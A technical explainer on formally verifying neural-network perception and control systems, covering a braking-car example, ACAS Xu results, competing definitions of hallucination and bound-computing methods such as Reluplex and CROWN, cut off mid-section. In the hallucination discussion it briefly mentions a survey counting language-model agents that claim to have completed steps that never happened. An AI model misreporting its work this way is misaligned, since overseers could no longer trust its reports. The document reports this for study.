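# Formal verification that neural network perception and control systems avoid errors

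## The loop from sensor to action, and what formal verification means

Cars, aircraft and robots increasingly rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples, to interpret sensor data and choose actions. A driver-assistance system may use one network to estimate the distance to the car ahead from a camera image and another to decide how hard to brake. Such networks are usually right, but nobody can list in advance all the inputs they will get wrong. Formal verification attempts to determine, by mathematical proof, whether a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. Engineers have long applied it to conventional software and control systems, but most of the work on neural networks dates from the past decade.

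### The closed loop

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) divides a system that steers by camera into four parts. A sensor produces an image of the surroundings. A perception network uses the image to estimate the state, the few numbers that describe the situation, such as position, heading, speed or distance to an obstacle. A controller, often also a neural network, turns that estimate into an action. The action moves the plant, the control engineer's term for the physical system, into a new state, where the camera records the next image. The paper's example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. The network estimates how far the aircraft has drifted from the centre line, and the controller steers it back. Lane-keeping assistants and adaptive cruise controls already on the road have much the same structure.

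One pass through this closed loop fits on a line:

next state = plant(state, controller(perception(camera(state, conditions))))

"Conditions" stands for everything that alters the image without being part of the state: lighting, weather, the paint on the car ahead.

Each pass through the loop starts where the last one ended, so an error in perception also affects later passes. If the distance estimate is too long, the car brakes late, and the next image is taken when the car is closer and moving faster than it should be. However, a wrong estimate followed by good ones may do no harm. A result about a network alone is therefore different from a result about the loop, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) use this distinction to sort the literature in *NNLander-VeriF*. Component-level verification checks that inputs from one set give outputs in another, while system-level verification follows the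 whole system through time. They study an aircraft on its landing approach, where a single network maps camera images directly to control actions, so perception and control are one component.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long calculation on a list of numbers. For a greyscale photograph the list holds the brightness of each pixel. The network processes it in layers, and each layer consists of nodes. To get the value of a node, the program multiplies every value in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The activation function that matters most in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one by zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). With V for the list of values in a layer, W for its table of weights and B for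 its biases, layer i computes

Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ).

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method on a network small enough to follow by hand. It has one input x, two hidden nodes with the values max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds the two. The hidden nodes hold 3 and 0 when x = 3, and 0 and 3 when x = −3, so the output is 3 in both cases. The network computes the absolute value of x.

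Each ReLU works as a switch that either passes its input on or blocks it. Once the position of every switch is known, the rest is linear arithmetic. But n switches allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of positions, which is more than 10⁹⁰ for a modest network of 300 ReLUs.

A reviewer cannot tell whether a neural network brakes well by reading its code, which is a few lines of multiplication and addition that are the same for a network that brakes badly. The difference is in the weights, which training adjusted until the outputs fitted the examples. In conventional braking software, a reviewer can look for the line that compares the distance with a threshold, but a network has no such line. It has at least thousands of weights. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists about 13,000 parameters for the smallest well-known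 aviation example and 138 million for an image classifier in the same contest. Perception networks can have billions, according to Mitra and colleagues.

### Testing and proof

Work on the aviation example also gave the field its present shape. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is clear of conflict. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified flight hardware, so researchers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that no number of simulations could rule out faults in networks that respond to a continuous range of inputs, and in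 2017 they published Reluplex, a solver that could examine the networks as a whole. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes, while each ACAS Xu network has 300. The networks have been a standard test problem ever since. In the 2026 competition, each of the 186 ACAS Xu checks had a limit of 116 seconds, whereas the original runs had taken from seconds to days.

Testing means running the system on a sample of cases, in simulation or on the road. It works on the full system with all its complications, but it only provides knowledge about the cases in the sample. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed how easily random testing can miss failures. They simulated the ACAS Xu networks in a closed loop, assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant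 speed. They ran a batch of 1.5 million random encounters and repeated this a hundred times. A batch found 17 near-collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their altitudes were converging, which means most of the converging batches found none.

A systematic search backwards through the loop from the collision states usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and it found them in regions that random sampling had missed. With converging altitudes, the highest own-aircraft speed in any near-collision from the random runs was 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a case at 964. In another case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system advised a turn that took it back into that path.

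This is consistent with the 2017 proofs, which covered only one run of one network at a time. Whether a collision occurs depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft responds to them.

### Specifications and verdicts

A proof requires a specification, which is a mathematical statement of which inputs are considered (the precondition) and what must be true of the outputs (the postcondition). For example, one ACAS Xu requirement is that the system must not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The precondition describes this situation as a set of inequalities. The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, its bearing is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and its heading relative to the own aircraft's is at least 3.10 radians, which is nearly opposite. The own aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or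 more. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" must not be the network's preferred advice for any combination of values in those ranges.

A verifier, the program that checks such a statement, can return one of three verdicts. *Proved* means that the postcondition holds for every input the precondition allows. *Refuted* means that the verifier found a counterexample, an input on which the network breaks the requirement. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. *Unknown* means that the verifier ran out of time or that its method was too coarse to decide. Katz and colleagues got all three verdicts. They proved the head-on requirement for the 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours of computing. For a requirement about large vertical separation, they found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, an error to be corrected by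 retraining. The verifier ran out of time on a requirement that banned strong turns at large vertical separation.

They also found that 35 of 36 networks violated a requirement, but then decided that the networks were acceptable. The requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is far away and slow, but the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. Verification only checks a network against the requirement as written, and that requirement can be wrong.

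A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Of the two, only soundness is essential to a safety argument, because an unsound proof is worse than no answer. The annual competition's scoring reflects this. Ladner and colleagues report that it awards 10 points for a correct verdict and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

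Many sound verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but may also contain impossible ones. In the absolute-value network, if x ranges from −1 to 1, each hidden node lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The true outputs only reach 1, because the two nodes are never large at the same time, but bounding each node separately ignores this. The bound of 2 is enough to prove that the output stays below 2.5. It can't prove that the output stays below 1.5, even though this is true, so the verdict is "unknown". If the specification requires an output below 0.9, the input x = 1 is a counterexample. Treating negative and positive x as separate cases lowers the bound to 1, which proves the 1.5 specification. This doubles the work, and much of the skill in verification is deciding where such extra work is worthwhile.

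The same reasoning applies to the loop. The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states the system can be in at that time, starting from a given set of states. If an over-approximation of the reachable set contains no unsafe state at any time, neither does the true set, so the system is safe. If it does contain an unsafe state, the analysis is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach that state.

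Requirements are harder to specify for camera images than for the five numerical inputs of each ACAS Xu network. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out that a requirement about all images of a car five metres ahead has no precise mathematical form, because nobody can write down the set of those images. The set depends on the car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road. The paper uses a second network to generate the images, so the requirement covers all the images that network can produce.

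### An emergency braking system

The system that Cai and colleagues used to try this out is simple enough to serve as an example throughout. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and has to stop before reaching it. The state consists of two numbers, the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second. A forward-facing camera delivers an image of 32 by 32 pixels, which in the greyscale version means 1,024 brightness values. A perception network turns the image into an estimate of the distance. The controller, a network with two ReLU layers of 400 and 300 nodes, takes that estimate together with the true speed and returns a braking command u between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). This happens 20 times a second. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give the motion of the car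 over one step of 0.05 seconds as

next d = d − 0.05 v

next v = v − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u).

The car thus loses speed at 2.53 m/s² with the brake off and at 7.93 m/s² with the brake fully on. It starts anywhere from 0 to 60 metres away, at any speed from 0 to 30 m/s. The specification requires that it stop within 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, and that d never fall to zero before then. Even a car that starts at 30 m/s and never brakes stops within the time limit, so only the distance requirement can be violated.

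At a deceleration a, a car travelling at speed v stops in about v²/(2a) metres. If full braking from 20 m/s takes 25 metres, a car that starts braking 30 metres from an obstacle stops 5 metres short of it. If a wrong distance estimate keeps the brake off for the first second, or 20 images, the car travels 20 metres before braking, needs 45 metres in total, and hits the obstacle. If the car starts only 10 metres away at 20 m/s, no controller could prevent the crash, however good its perception. It is therefore more useful to ask from which starting states the system is safe than whether it is safe in general.

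Cai and colleagues divided the starting states into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each covering 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed. They ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each cell. A single crash rules a cell out. A cell with no crashes could still be unsafe, because it contains infinitely many starting states, and the car may see a different sequence of images from each one. Showing that the cell is safe requires a proof that covers all of them.

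## What counts as an error and what counts as a hallucination

The emergency braking system can misperceive in only one way, because an obstacle is always there and the perception network only estimates how far away it is. A car on a public road can go wrong in more ways. Its perception network may report a pedestrian on an empty crossing, or miss one who is there. It may detect the pedestrian but get the position or speed wrong. If the car plans ahead, it may wrongly predict, for example, that the van in front will keep moving when it is about to stop. The controller may also choose an unsafe action even though the estimate it received was correct.

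These errors need different checks. To find out whether a reported pedestrian exists, or whether a distance is right, an engineer needs the true state of the road at that moment, from a second sensor, a simulator or a human label. Predictions are easier to check because the true outcome is known a moment later, although the car may already have acted on a wrong prediction. An engineer can check an action that follows a correct estimate without an image. For example, the car's equations of motion are enough to show that braking at half strength from 20 m/s will not stop it within 26 metres.

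Errors also spread from one component to the next. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) survey the use of foundation models in cars. These are large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They link "ghost objects" to phantom braking and sudden swerves. They also point out that most current designs treat the perception module's output as absolute truth, so a slight error in another vehicle's heading can lead to a serious planning failure.

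### How often current models misread images

General-purpose AI models still make mistakes on pictures that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, some in text and some with images. The questions come in families of four close variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a group have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

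The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When scored on consistency across repeated runs and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. The same models solved every family when given four attempts, so they failed because they were inconsistent, not because they were unable to solve the questions.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text. The 73% is a share of all errors, not the rate at which models fail on images. The questions were also selected, since each family grew from a seed question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in at least one of four attempts. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), current models likewise showed consistent weaknesses on 2,876 short-answer questions that people find easy, ranging from reading text to tracking objects.

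These benchmarks did not test the dedicated perception networks that steer cars and aircraft, so their scores do not apply to those networks. But the difference between accuracy on one try and consistency matters for a closed loop. A camera that takes 20 images a second produces 1,200 a minute, so a perception network that is right 97% of the time is wrong on about 36 of them. If the errors are scattered, the next good estimate may correct for each one. But the car relies on wrong estimates for almost two seconds if all 36 come in a row, perhaps because the sun is low.

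### Competing definitions of hallucination

Researchers disagree about which of these errors are hallucinations. In *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making*, Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell (2024) describe a car that relies on a vision-language model, a foundation model that takes both images and text. The model sends the car to a petrol station that has closed, plans a route against traffic, and reacts to pedestrians who are not there. The paper calls all three hallucinations, although only the last is an error of perception.

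*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it for any statement that the source did not support, even a true one, and later work extended it to factual errors in general. In the paper's example, a model is given a text saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true but contradicts the source.

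Liu and colleagues argue that such disagreements come from three choices that researchers often leave unstated. The reference world model defines what is true through a set of possible states and histories, with rules about which combinations can occur. The view function determines which part of that world the model can observe. The conflict policy determines which source prevails when two disagree. Together, these choices determine whether each claim in an output is true, false or unknown. They count an output as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false.

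In the braking example, the reference world consists of the true distance and speed, and the view is the camera image. The example would also need a conflict policy if the car had a radar whose readings conflicted with the camera's. If the obstacle is 30 metres away and the network outputs 32, the claim "32 metres" is false, but "32 metres, give or take 3" is true. No perception network is exact, so Liu and colleagues leave the designer of each evaluation to decide how precisely to interpret each output.

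One paper's definition of hallucination deliberately excludes planning errors, in which a system has a correct picture of the world but acts badly on it. Omissions are harder to classify. The paper discusses a software agent whose internal picture of a web page omits the "Submit" button. If the agent replies that it is unsure how to proceed, it has claimed nothing false, but the task still fails. A perception network that leaves a pedestrian off its list of objects may likewise have made no false claim. However, if the planner treats everything not on the list as free road, the omission amounts to a false claim that the road is clear.

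The definition also does not depend on whether the model had the information to answer correctly. A wrong answer about a Nobel Prize is a hallucination even if the model had no documents to draw on. For a system that works from sensor data, misreading a clear image should be distinguished from guessing from a foggy one, because better training can correct the misreading but cannot supply information missing from the image. From here on, therefore, a hallucination is an output that makes a false claim about the world that the measurement does not establish. A correct guess about a pedestrian hidden in fog is not a hallucination, because it is true. If a faulty radar returns a clear echo from an empty road and the network reports an obstacle, that is not a hallucination either, because the false information came from the sensor.

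*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) studies prediction errors in world models, in the more usual sense of networks that predict the next state from the current state and an action. The reference world model of Liu and colleagues is the standard of truth against which such a network would be judged. *MEND* defines a hallucination as a predicted state that cannot follow from the current state under the action taken.

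A wrong prediction may be a state that no action could produce, or one that a different action would have produced. Suppose the braking car is 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s. One step later it is 29 metres away, whatever the controller does, and its speed is between 19.60 m/s with full braking and 19.87 m/s with none. A predicted distance of 31 metres is therefore impossible under any action, whereas a predicted speed of 19.87 m/s is wrong if the brake is fully on but correct if it is off.

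This definition is mathematically precise but narrow. It takes the current state as given, so it does not cover misread images. When several futures are possible, it also allows a prediction of any of them. If the van ahead might turn left or right, a prediction that it will turn left is not a hallucination even if it then turns right. When the dynamics allow only one outcome, as in the simulated environments that Alrasheed and colleagues used, the set of possible futures is a single point. Every inexact prediction then lies outside the set, so in practice the definition needs a threshold.

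World models often predict many steps ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next, so errors accumulate. In one maze, the predicted position had drifted by step 17 into an area the real agent never visited. The errors were also concentrated in parts of the scene, with the most suspicious fifth of the image patches containing about a third of the total error after one step and more than 80% in long predictions.

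Chakraborty and colleagues use a much wider definition, intended to cover planning and control as well as question answering. They call an output a hallucination if it looks plausible but violates a constraint, departs from desired behaviour or is irrelevant to the task. In a control task, the constraint might be that the robot can physically perform the action, and the desired behaviour might be to finish efficiently. Wu and colleagues apply this definition to driving, where the constraints include traffic law and the desired behaviour includes fuel efficiency and passenger comfort, so a safe but wasteful acceleration can be a hallucination. Since each developer chooses the constraints and may drop some of the criteria, two systems with the same reported hallucination rate may differ greatly in how often they are wrong about the world.

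*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents built on language models, gives the widest definition of hallucination. It covers "fictitious or erroneous operations" in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication, including flawed plans, outdated memories, false messages between agents and claims to have completed steps that never happened. It also includes perception errors caused by lens distortion or a drifting motion sensor, which fits poorly with the survey's own description of hallucinations as errors that arise within the agent. The definition groups together faults that need different repairs, since a new lens may fix distortion but not a flawed plan.

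The definitions apply to the five kinds of error as follows.

| Error | Liu and colleagues | Alrasheed and colleagues | Chakraborty and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported pedestrian who is not there | Yes | Only in a predicted scene | Yes | Yes |
| Missed pedestrian | If the output implies a clear road | Only in a predicted scene | If a constraint requires a complete report | Yes |
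| Wrong distance or speed | If the error exceeds the claimed precision | Only in a predicted scene | If it violates a constraint | If the deviation is significant |
| Wrong prediction | If stated as fact | If the state cannot follow from the action | If it violates a constraint | Not treated separately |
| Unsafe action from a correct estimate | No | No | Yes, if it looks plausible | Yes, if the plan is flawed |

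Research on image reconstruction uses another definition of hallucination, based on details that a method transfers from one image into another where they do not belong.

### Why "pedestrian" has no definition in pixels

To prove that a network never reports a pedestrian who is not there, a verifier would need a precondition that describes all images without a pedestrian. Nobody can write down that set, just as nobody can write down Cai and colleagues' set of images of a car five metres ahead. An image of a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat at noon and an image of one in a dark coat at night may share hardly any pixel values. The night image may be much closer, pixel by pixel, to an image of the same road without the pedestrian.

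Listing the images would not work either, because even at the braking system's 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible images, almost all of them noise. A formula that picked out exactly the images with a pedestrian would be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary. If engineers used a second network as the definition, they would prove only that the two networks agree. Whether a pedestrian is present is also a fact about the street rather than the image, since a life-sized poster can produce the same pixels as a person.

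Researchers avoid the problem by proving something else. One option is consistency under small changes. The engineer takes an image x⁰ that a person has labelled, and requires that

for every image x with |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, the network gives x the same label as x⁰.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the requirement covers every image in which no pixel has changed by more than one per cent of the full range. It needs only one labelled example, not a definition of a pedestrian. However, it covers very little of what happens on a road, because a pedestrian who takes one step to the left changes many pixels by far more than ε. Consistent outputs can also be wrong. For a network that estimates distance, the requirement is that the estimate change by no more than some δ, and a network that gives the same distance for every image satisfies it.

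Consistency checks on language models have the same weakness. Chakraborty and colleagues describe methods that sample several answers to the same question and look for contradictions, without needing a reference answer. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but answers that are consistent with each other can all be wrong.

Another option is agreement with a known state. Instead of starting from an image and asking what it shows, the engineer starts from a state s and conditions c, generates the image, and compares the network's estimate with the distance d(s), which is known in advance:

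|perception(camera(s, c)) − d(s)| ≤ δ for all s and c in the chosen sets.

Liu and colleagues recommend the same approach for testing language models. For example, a program can use the board and the rules of chess to check a claim that White can capture the queen, without a human judge. For a camera, the engineer needs a simulator or a perception surrogate. A surrogate is a model that produces the images a camera could give in each state, such as the image-generating network of Cai and colleagues. A real camera may produce images that the surrogate cannot.

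The remaining option is to leave perception out and specify only that the whole system must be safe. For the braking car, this means d must stay above zero until the car has stopped. A wrong estimate is acceptable if the car still stops in time. The proof still has to connect states with images, either through a camera model or through a bound on the perception error. Engineers can work backwards from the safety requirement to find how large an error the system can tolerate.

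A requirement that the car never hit the obstacle can be too easy to meet. A car that brakes all the time meets it, and so does one that brakes for phantom pedestrians, but on a real road the driver behind might hit the car. The specification therefore also has to limit unnecessary braking, for example by requiring that the brake stay off while the obstacle is beyond a certain distance.

### What an error costs

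The braking car shows how much the harm from an error depends on its direction. From 20 m/s, full braking at 7.93 m/s² stops the car in about 25.2 metres. Suppose the controller holds 20 m/s until the estimated distance to the obstacle is 25.2 metres, then brakes fully. If the network underestimates the distance by 2 metres, the car stops 2 metres before the obstacle. If it overestimates the distance by 2 metres, the car starts braking with only 23.2 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 5.6 m/s, or 20 km/h.

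The impact speed follows from a short calculation. With a for the deceleration and s for the stopping distance v²/(2a), a car that brakes e metres late has only s − e metres left, and the square of its speed at the obstacle is

v² − 2a(s − e) = 2ae.

The initial speed cancels out, so the impact speed is √(2ae), where a is the braking deceleration and e is the overestimate of distance, for any e no longer than the stopping distance. An overestimate of half a metre gives an impact speed of 2.8 m/s, and one of 4 metres gives 8.0 m/s. In the equations of Akinwande and colleagues, the car also slows a little with the brake off, which reduces the impact speed for a 2-metre overestimate from 5.6 to 4.6 m/s.

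Missing the obstacle can have the same effect as misjudging its distance. At 20 m/s the car travels 1 metre between images, so a network that misses the obstacle in two consecutive images just when braking is due also makes the car brake 2 metres late.

How much harm an error does also depends on the car's state. If the car is 60 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, a single estimate that is 2 metres too long has no effect, because braking is not due for about another 34 images. At 5 m/s the car can stop in 1.6 metres, so a persistent overestimate of 2 metres is longer than the stopping distance, and the car hits the obstacle at the full 5 m/s before the controller brakes.

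The usual measures of accuracy don't capture these differences. A network that always underestimates the distance by 2 metres has the same average absolute error as one that always overestimates it by 2 metres, but with this controller only the overestimate causes crashes. Engineers therefore need an upper limit on how far the network can overestimate the distance. If they can prove that the overestimate never exceeds 2 metres, the controller can start braking at an estimated 27.2 metres, and the car will stop in time.

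## How the output of a single network is bounded

To guarantee that the braking car's network never overestimates the distance by more than 2 metres, an engineer has to bound the output of a single network. Suppose a photograph shows the obstacle 30 metres away, and the engineer wants to know whether a slightly altered version of it could produce an estimate above 32 metres. A verifier receives this as a query about two sets:

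is there an input x in P whose output f(x) lies in Q?

P contains the inputs that the precondition allows, in this case every image in which no pixel differs from the photograph by more than ε. Q, the bad set, contains every output that breaks the postcondition, in this case every estimate above 32. The annual competition's problems take the same form. Ladner and colleagues explain that each problem file describes a counterexample, and a tool returns "unsat" if nothing fits the description and "sat" if something does.

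An image classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest, so Q contains every output in which a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. A verifier can check for these outputs by adding a final layer that subtracts each wrong class's score from the right class's score. With 100 classes, it then looks for lower bounds on 99 differences, and the label cannot change if all of those bounds are positive.

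The bad set for ACAS Xu has a different shape. These networks give the preferred advice the lowest score, so the head-on requirement fails only where "clear of conflict" scores below all four alternatives. A proof has to show that at every input in P at least one alternative scores as low or lower, though which alternative does so may vary across P.

A network with one ReLU is enough to show how the methods differ:

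y = ReLU(x) − x/2, for x between −1 and 1.

This equals x/2 for positive x and −x/2 for negative x, so the output is half the absolute value of x, and its true range is 0 to 0.5. Suppose the requirement is that y stays above −0.1. Then P is the interval from −1 to 1, and Q is every y of −0.1 or less. The requirement holds by a margin of 0.1, but some methods are too coarse to prove it.

### Exact encodings

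One approach is to write the whole network as a system of constraints and have a solver determine whether the system has a solution. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) handle logical formulas that also contain arithmetic, and Reluplex, the 2017 solver of Katz and colleagues, is one of them. With z for the output of the ReLU, the constraints in the example are

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = z − x/2, y ≤ −0.1, z = ReLU(x).

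All the constraints but the last are linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can solve those quickly. Reluplex extends the simplex method by allowing temporary violations of the ReLU constraints. It might start from x = 1 and z = 0, which gives y = −0.5 and satisfies every linear constraint, although ReLU(1) is 1. The solver then sets z to 1 to fix this. That makes y = 0.5, which is outside the bad set, so other values have to change.

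If repairs to the same ReLU keep failing, the solver splits the problem into two cases. When x ≥ 0 and z = x, the output is x/2. When x ≤ 0 and z = 0, the output is −x/2. The output is never negative in either case, so neither case has a solution and the requirement holds. Postponing the split saves computation in larger networks, because the solver can often settle the query without splitting on most of the ReLUs.

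NeuralSAT, a more recent tool, adds a technique from logic solvers called conflict-driven clause learning. When a combination of switch positions leads to a contradiction, the tool records the positions responsible and skips every later case that contains them.

Mixed-integer programming minimises or maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, where some variables can only take whole values. Each ReLU gets a variable s, which is 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. If the input to the ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities describe it exactly:

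z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ us, z ≤ x − l(1 − s).

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1. Setting s = 1 forces z = x, and setting s = 0 forces z = 0. A solver that minimises y under these constraints finds the true minimum of 0.

This encoding requires the bounds l and u for every ReLU in advance, and loose bounds slow the solver. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the last two competitions, uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks, after a faster method has supplied tight bounds.

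With exact arithmetic, both encodings are sound and complete. But the query is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

### Interval propagation

The sound method that needs the least computation passes a lower and an upper bound through the network in place of a single value. To find the lower bound of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. For the upper bound, it does the reverse. A ReLU turns the bounds l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

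In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −x/2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the bounds gives a range of −0.5 to 1.5 for y. This contains the true range of 0 to 0.5 but is four times as wide, and since it reaches below −0.1, the verdict is "unknown". As in the absolute-value network, bounding the terms separately ignores that both depend on the same x. An output of −0.5, for example, would require ReLU(x) to be 0 while x is 1, which is impossible. In a deep network, the excess width from each layer carries into the next, and the bounds often become useless after a few layers.

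### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation preserves the dependence on x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on and equals x. If u is at most 0, it is always off and equals 0. Only a ReLU whose input can have either sign is undecided and needs an approximation:

upper line: u(x − l)/(u − l)

lower line: ax, for any slope a from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example it is (x + 1)/2. Replacing ReLU(x) by this line gives

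y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 0.5,

which is the true maximum. The result is exact because the two terms in x cancel before the verifier inserts any numbers.

For the lower bound, replacing ReLU(x) by ax gives

y ≥ ax − x/2 = (a − 0.5)x.

With slope 0, the right-hand side is −x/2, whose minimum is −0.5 at x = 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With slope 0.5, the right-hand side is 0 for every x, so the verifier obtains the true minimum and proves the requirement.

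The mixed-integer encoding leads to the same upper line. If s may take any value between 0 and 1, rather than only 0 or 1, the inequalities allow every z from max(0, x) up to (x + 1)/2. These points form a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. Minimising y over the triangle also gives 0 in the example. This is a linear programme, an optimisation problem without whole-number variables, and solving one for every node of a large network is slow.

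CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on, avoids this by substituting backwards from the output. It starts by writing the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. To get a lower bound, it replaces each undecided ReLU with its lower line if its weight in the sum is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. The result is a linear expression in the values of the layer before. CROWN repeats this step until only the inputs remain, then sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression smallest. This takes a series of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

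The lines require values of l and u for each hidden node, so the verifier must first bound the earlier layers. Suppose the example had a second ReLU that took y as its input. With the interval bounds of −0.5 and 1.5, this ReLU would be undecided, and its upper line would be 0.75y + 0.375. At y's correct maximum of 0.5, this line gives an upper bound of 0.75 for the final output. With the tighter bounds of 0 and 0.5, the second ReLU is always on, needs no approximation, and has a maximum of 0.5. Tighter bounds in an early layer therefore leave fewer undecided ReLUs later.

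### Optimised slopes

CROWN fixes each lower slope by a simple rule. It picks 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. The areas are equal in the example, and both choices give a minimum of −0.5. For any slope a, the lower bound on y is

−|a − 0.5|.

This rises as a moves from either end towards 0.5, so a verifier can find the best slope by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the slope slightly in the direction that improves the result. The method is called α-CROWN, after the Greek letter for the slopes. In a real network every undecided ReLU has its own slope, and the verifier adjusts them all together. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN optimises the bounds on the hidden layers jointly with those on the output.

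Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the verifier can stop the optimisation at any time and still have a sound, though looser, bound. In larger networks, even the best slopes usually leave a gap between the bound and the true value, because the triangle around an undecided ReLU contains points that the ReLU cannot produce.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, starting with only the original query. It computes a bound for a case and removes the case if the bound proves the requirement. Otherwise it splits the case in two and puts both halves on the list. If the list becomes empty, the requirement holds. If a search within some case finds an input that breaks the requirement, the verifier returns it as a counterexample.

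Splitting the example at x = 0 leaves no undecided ReLU. The output is y = x/2 for x between 0 and 1, and y = −x/2 for x between −1 and 0. Linear bounds give a minimum of 0 in both cases, so these two cases are enough for a proof.

Interval bounds require more pieces. With them, the verifier proves the negative half immediately, since ReLU(x) is 0 there and −x/2 is not negative. In the positive half, it still bounds x and −x/2 separately, which gives a lower bound of −0.5. If it keeps halving the pieces it cannot prove, it ends up with five, the smallest running from 0 to 0.125. Each coarse bound takes little computation, but the verifier has to compute more of them.

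A verifier can divide a problem into cases by splitting an input's range or by fixing a ReLU as active or inactive. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs once gives 32 cases, but halving those of the 3,072 colour values in a small image would give 2³⁰⁷², or more than 10⁹²⁴. Tools therefore usually split on the ReLUs in large ReLU networks. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, chooses between the two methods on this basis.

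When a verifier fixes a ReLU deep inside a network as on or off, it is hard to restrict the inputs to those that match. In the example, suppose the verifier fixes the ReLU as on, so that y = x/2, but still minimises over the original range of −1 to 1. It gets −0.5 at x = −1, where the ReLU is off. Here it could cut the range to 0 to 1, but in a deep network the inputs that turn a ReLU on form a complicated region, not a box.

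β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound with a penalty. In this case x is never negative, so subtracting βx from x/2, for any β of 0 or more, can only lower the result. The verifier can therefore use

y ≥ x/2 − βx

and minimise the right-hand side over the whole range from −1 to 1. With β = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0, so the bound is exact again. Gradient ascent finds the values of β together with the slopes, and a GPU can process many cases at once.

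The number of cases can still double with each additional split, so much recent work aims to discard cases sooner. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of node values. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes another addition to α,β-CROWN called Clip-and-Verify, which removes the parts of a case that the bounds have already settled. Clip-and-Verify cut the problem size and running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

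### Zonotopes and star sets

Other tools pass a geometric set through the network and check whether the set that comes out touches Q. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of terms, each with its own variable that ranges from −1 to 1. In the example, x is simply e₁, the first such variable. A common way to enclose the undecided ReLU is between two parallel lines, 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, with a new variable e₂ for the position between them:

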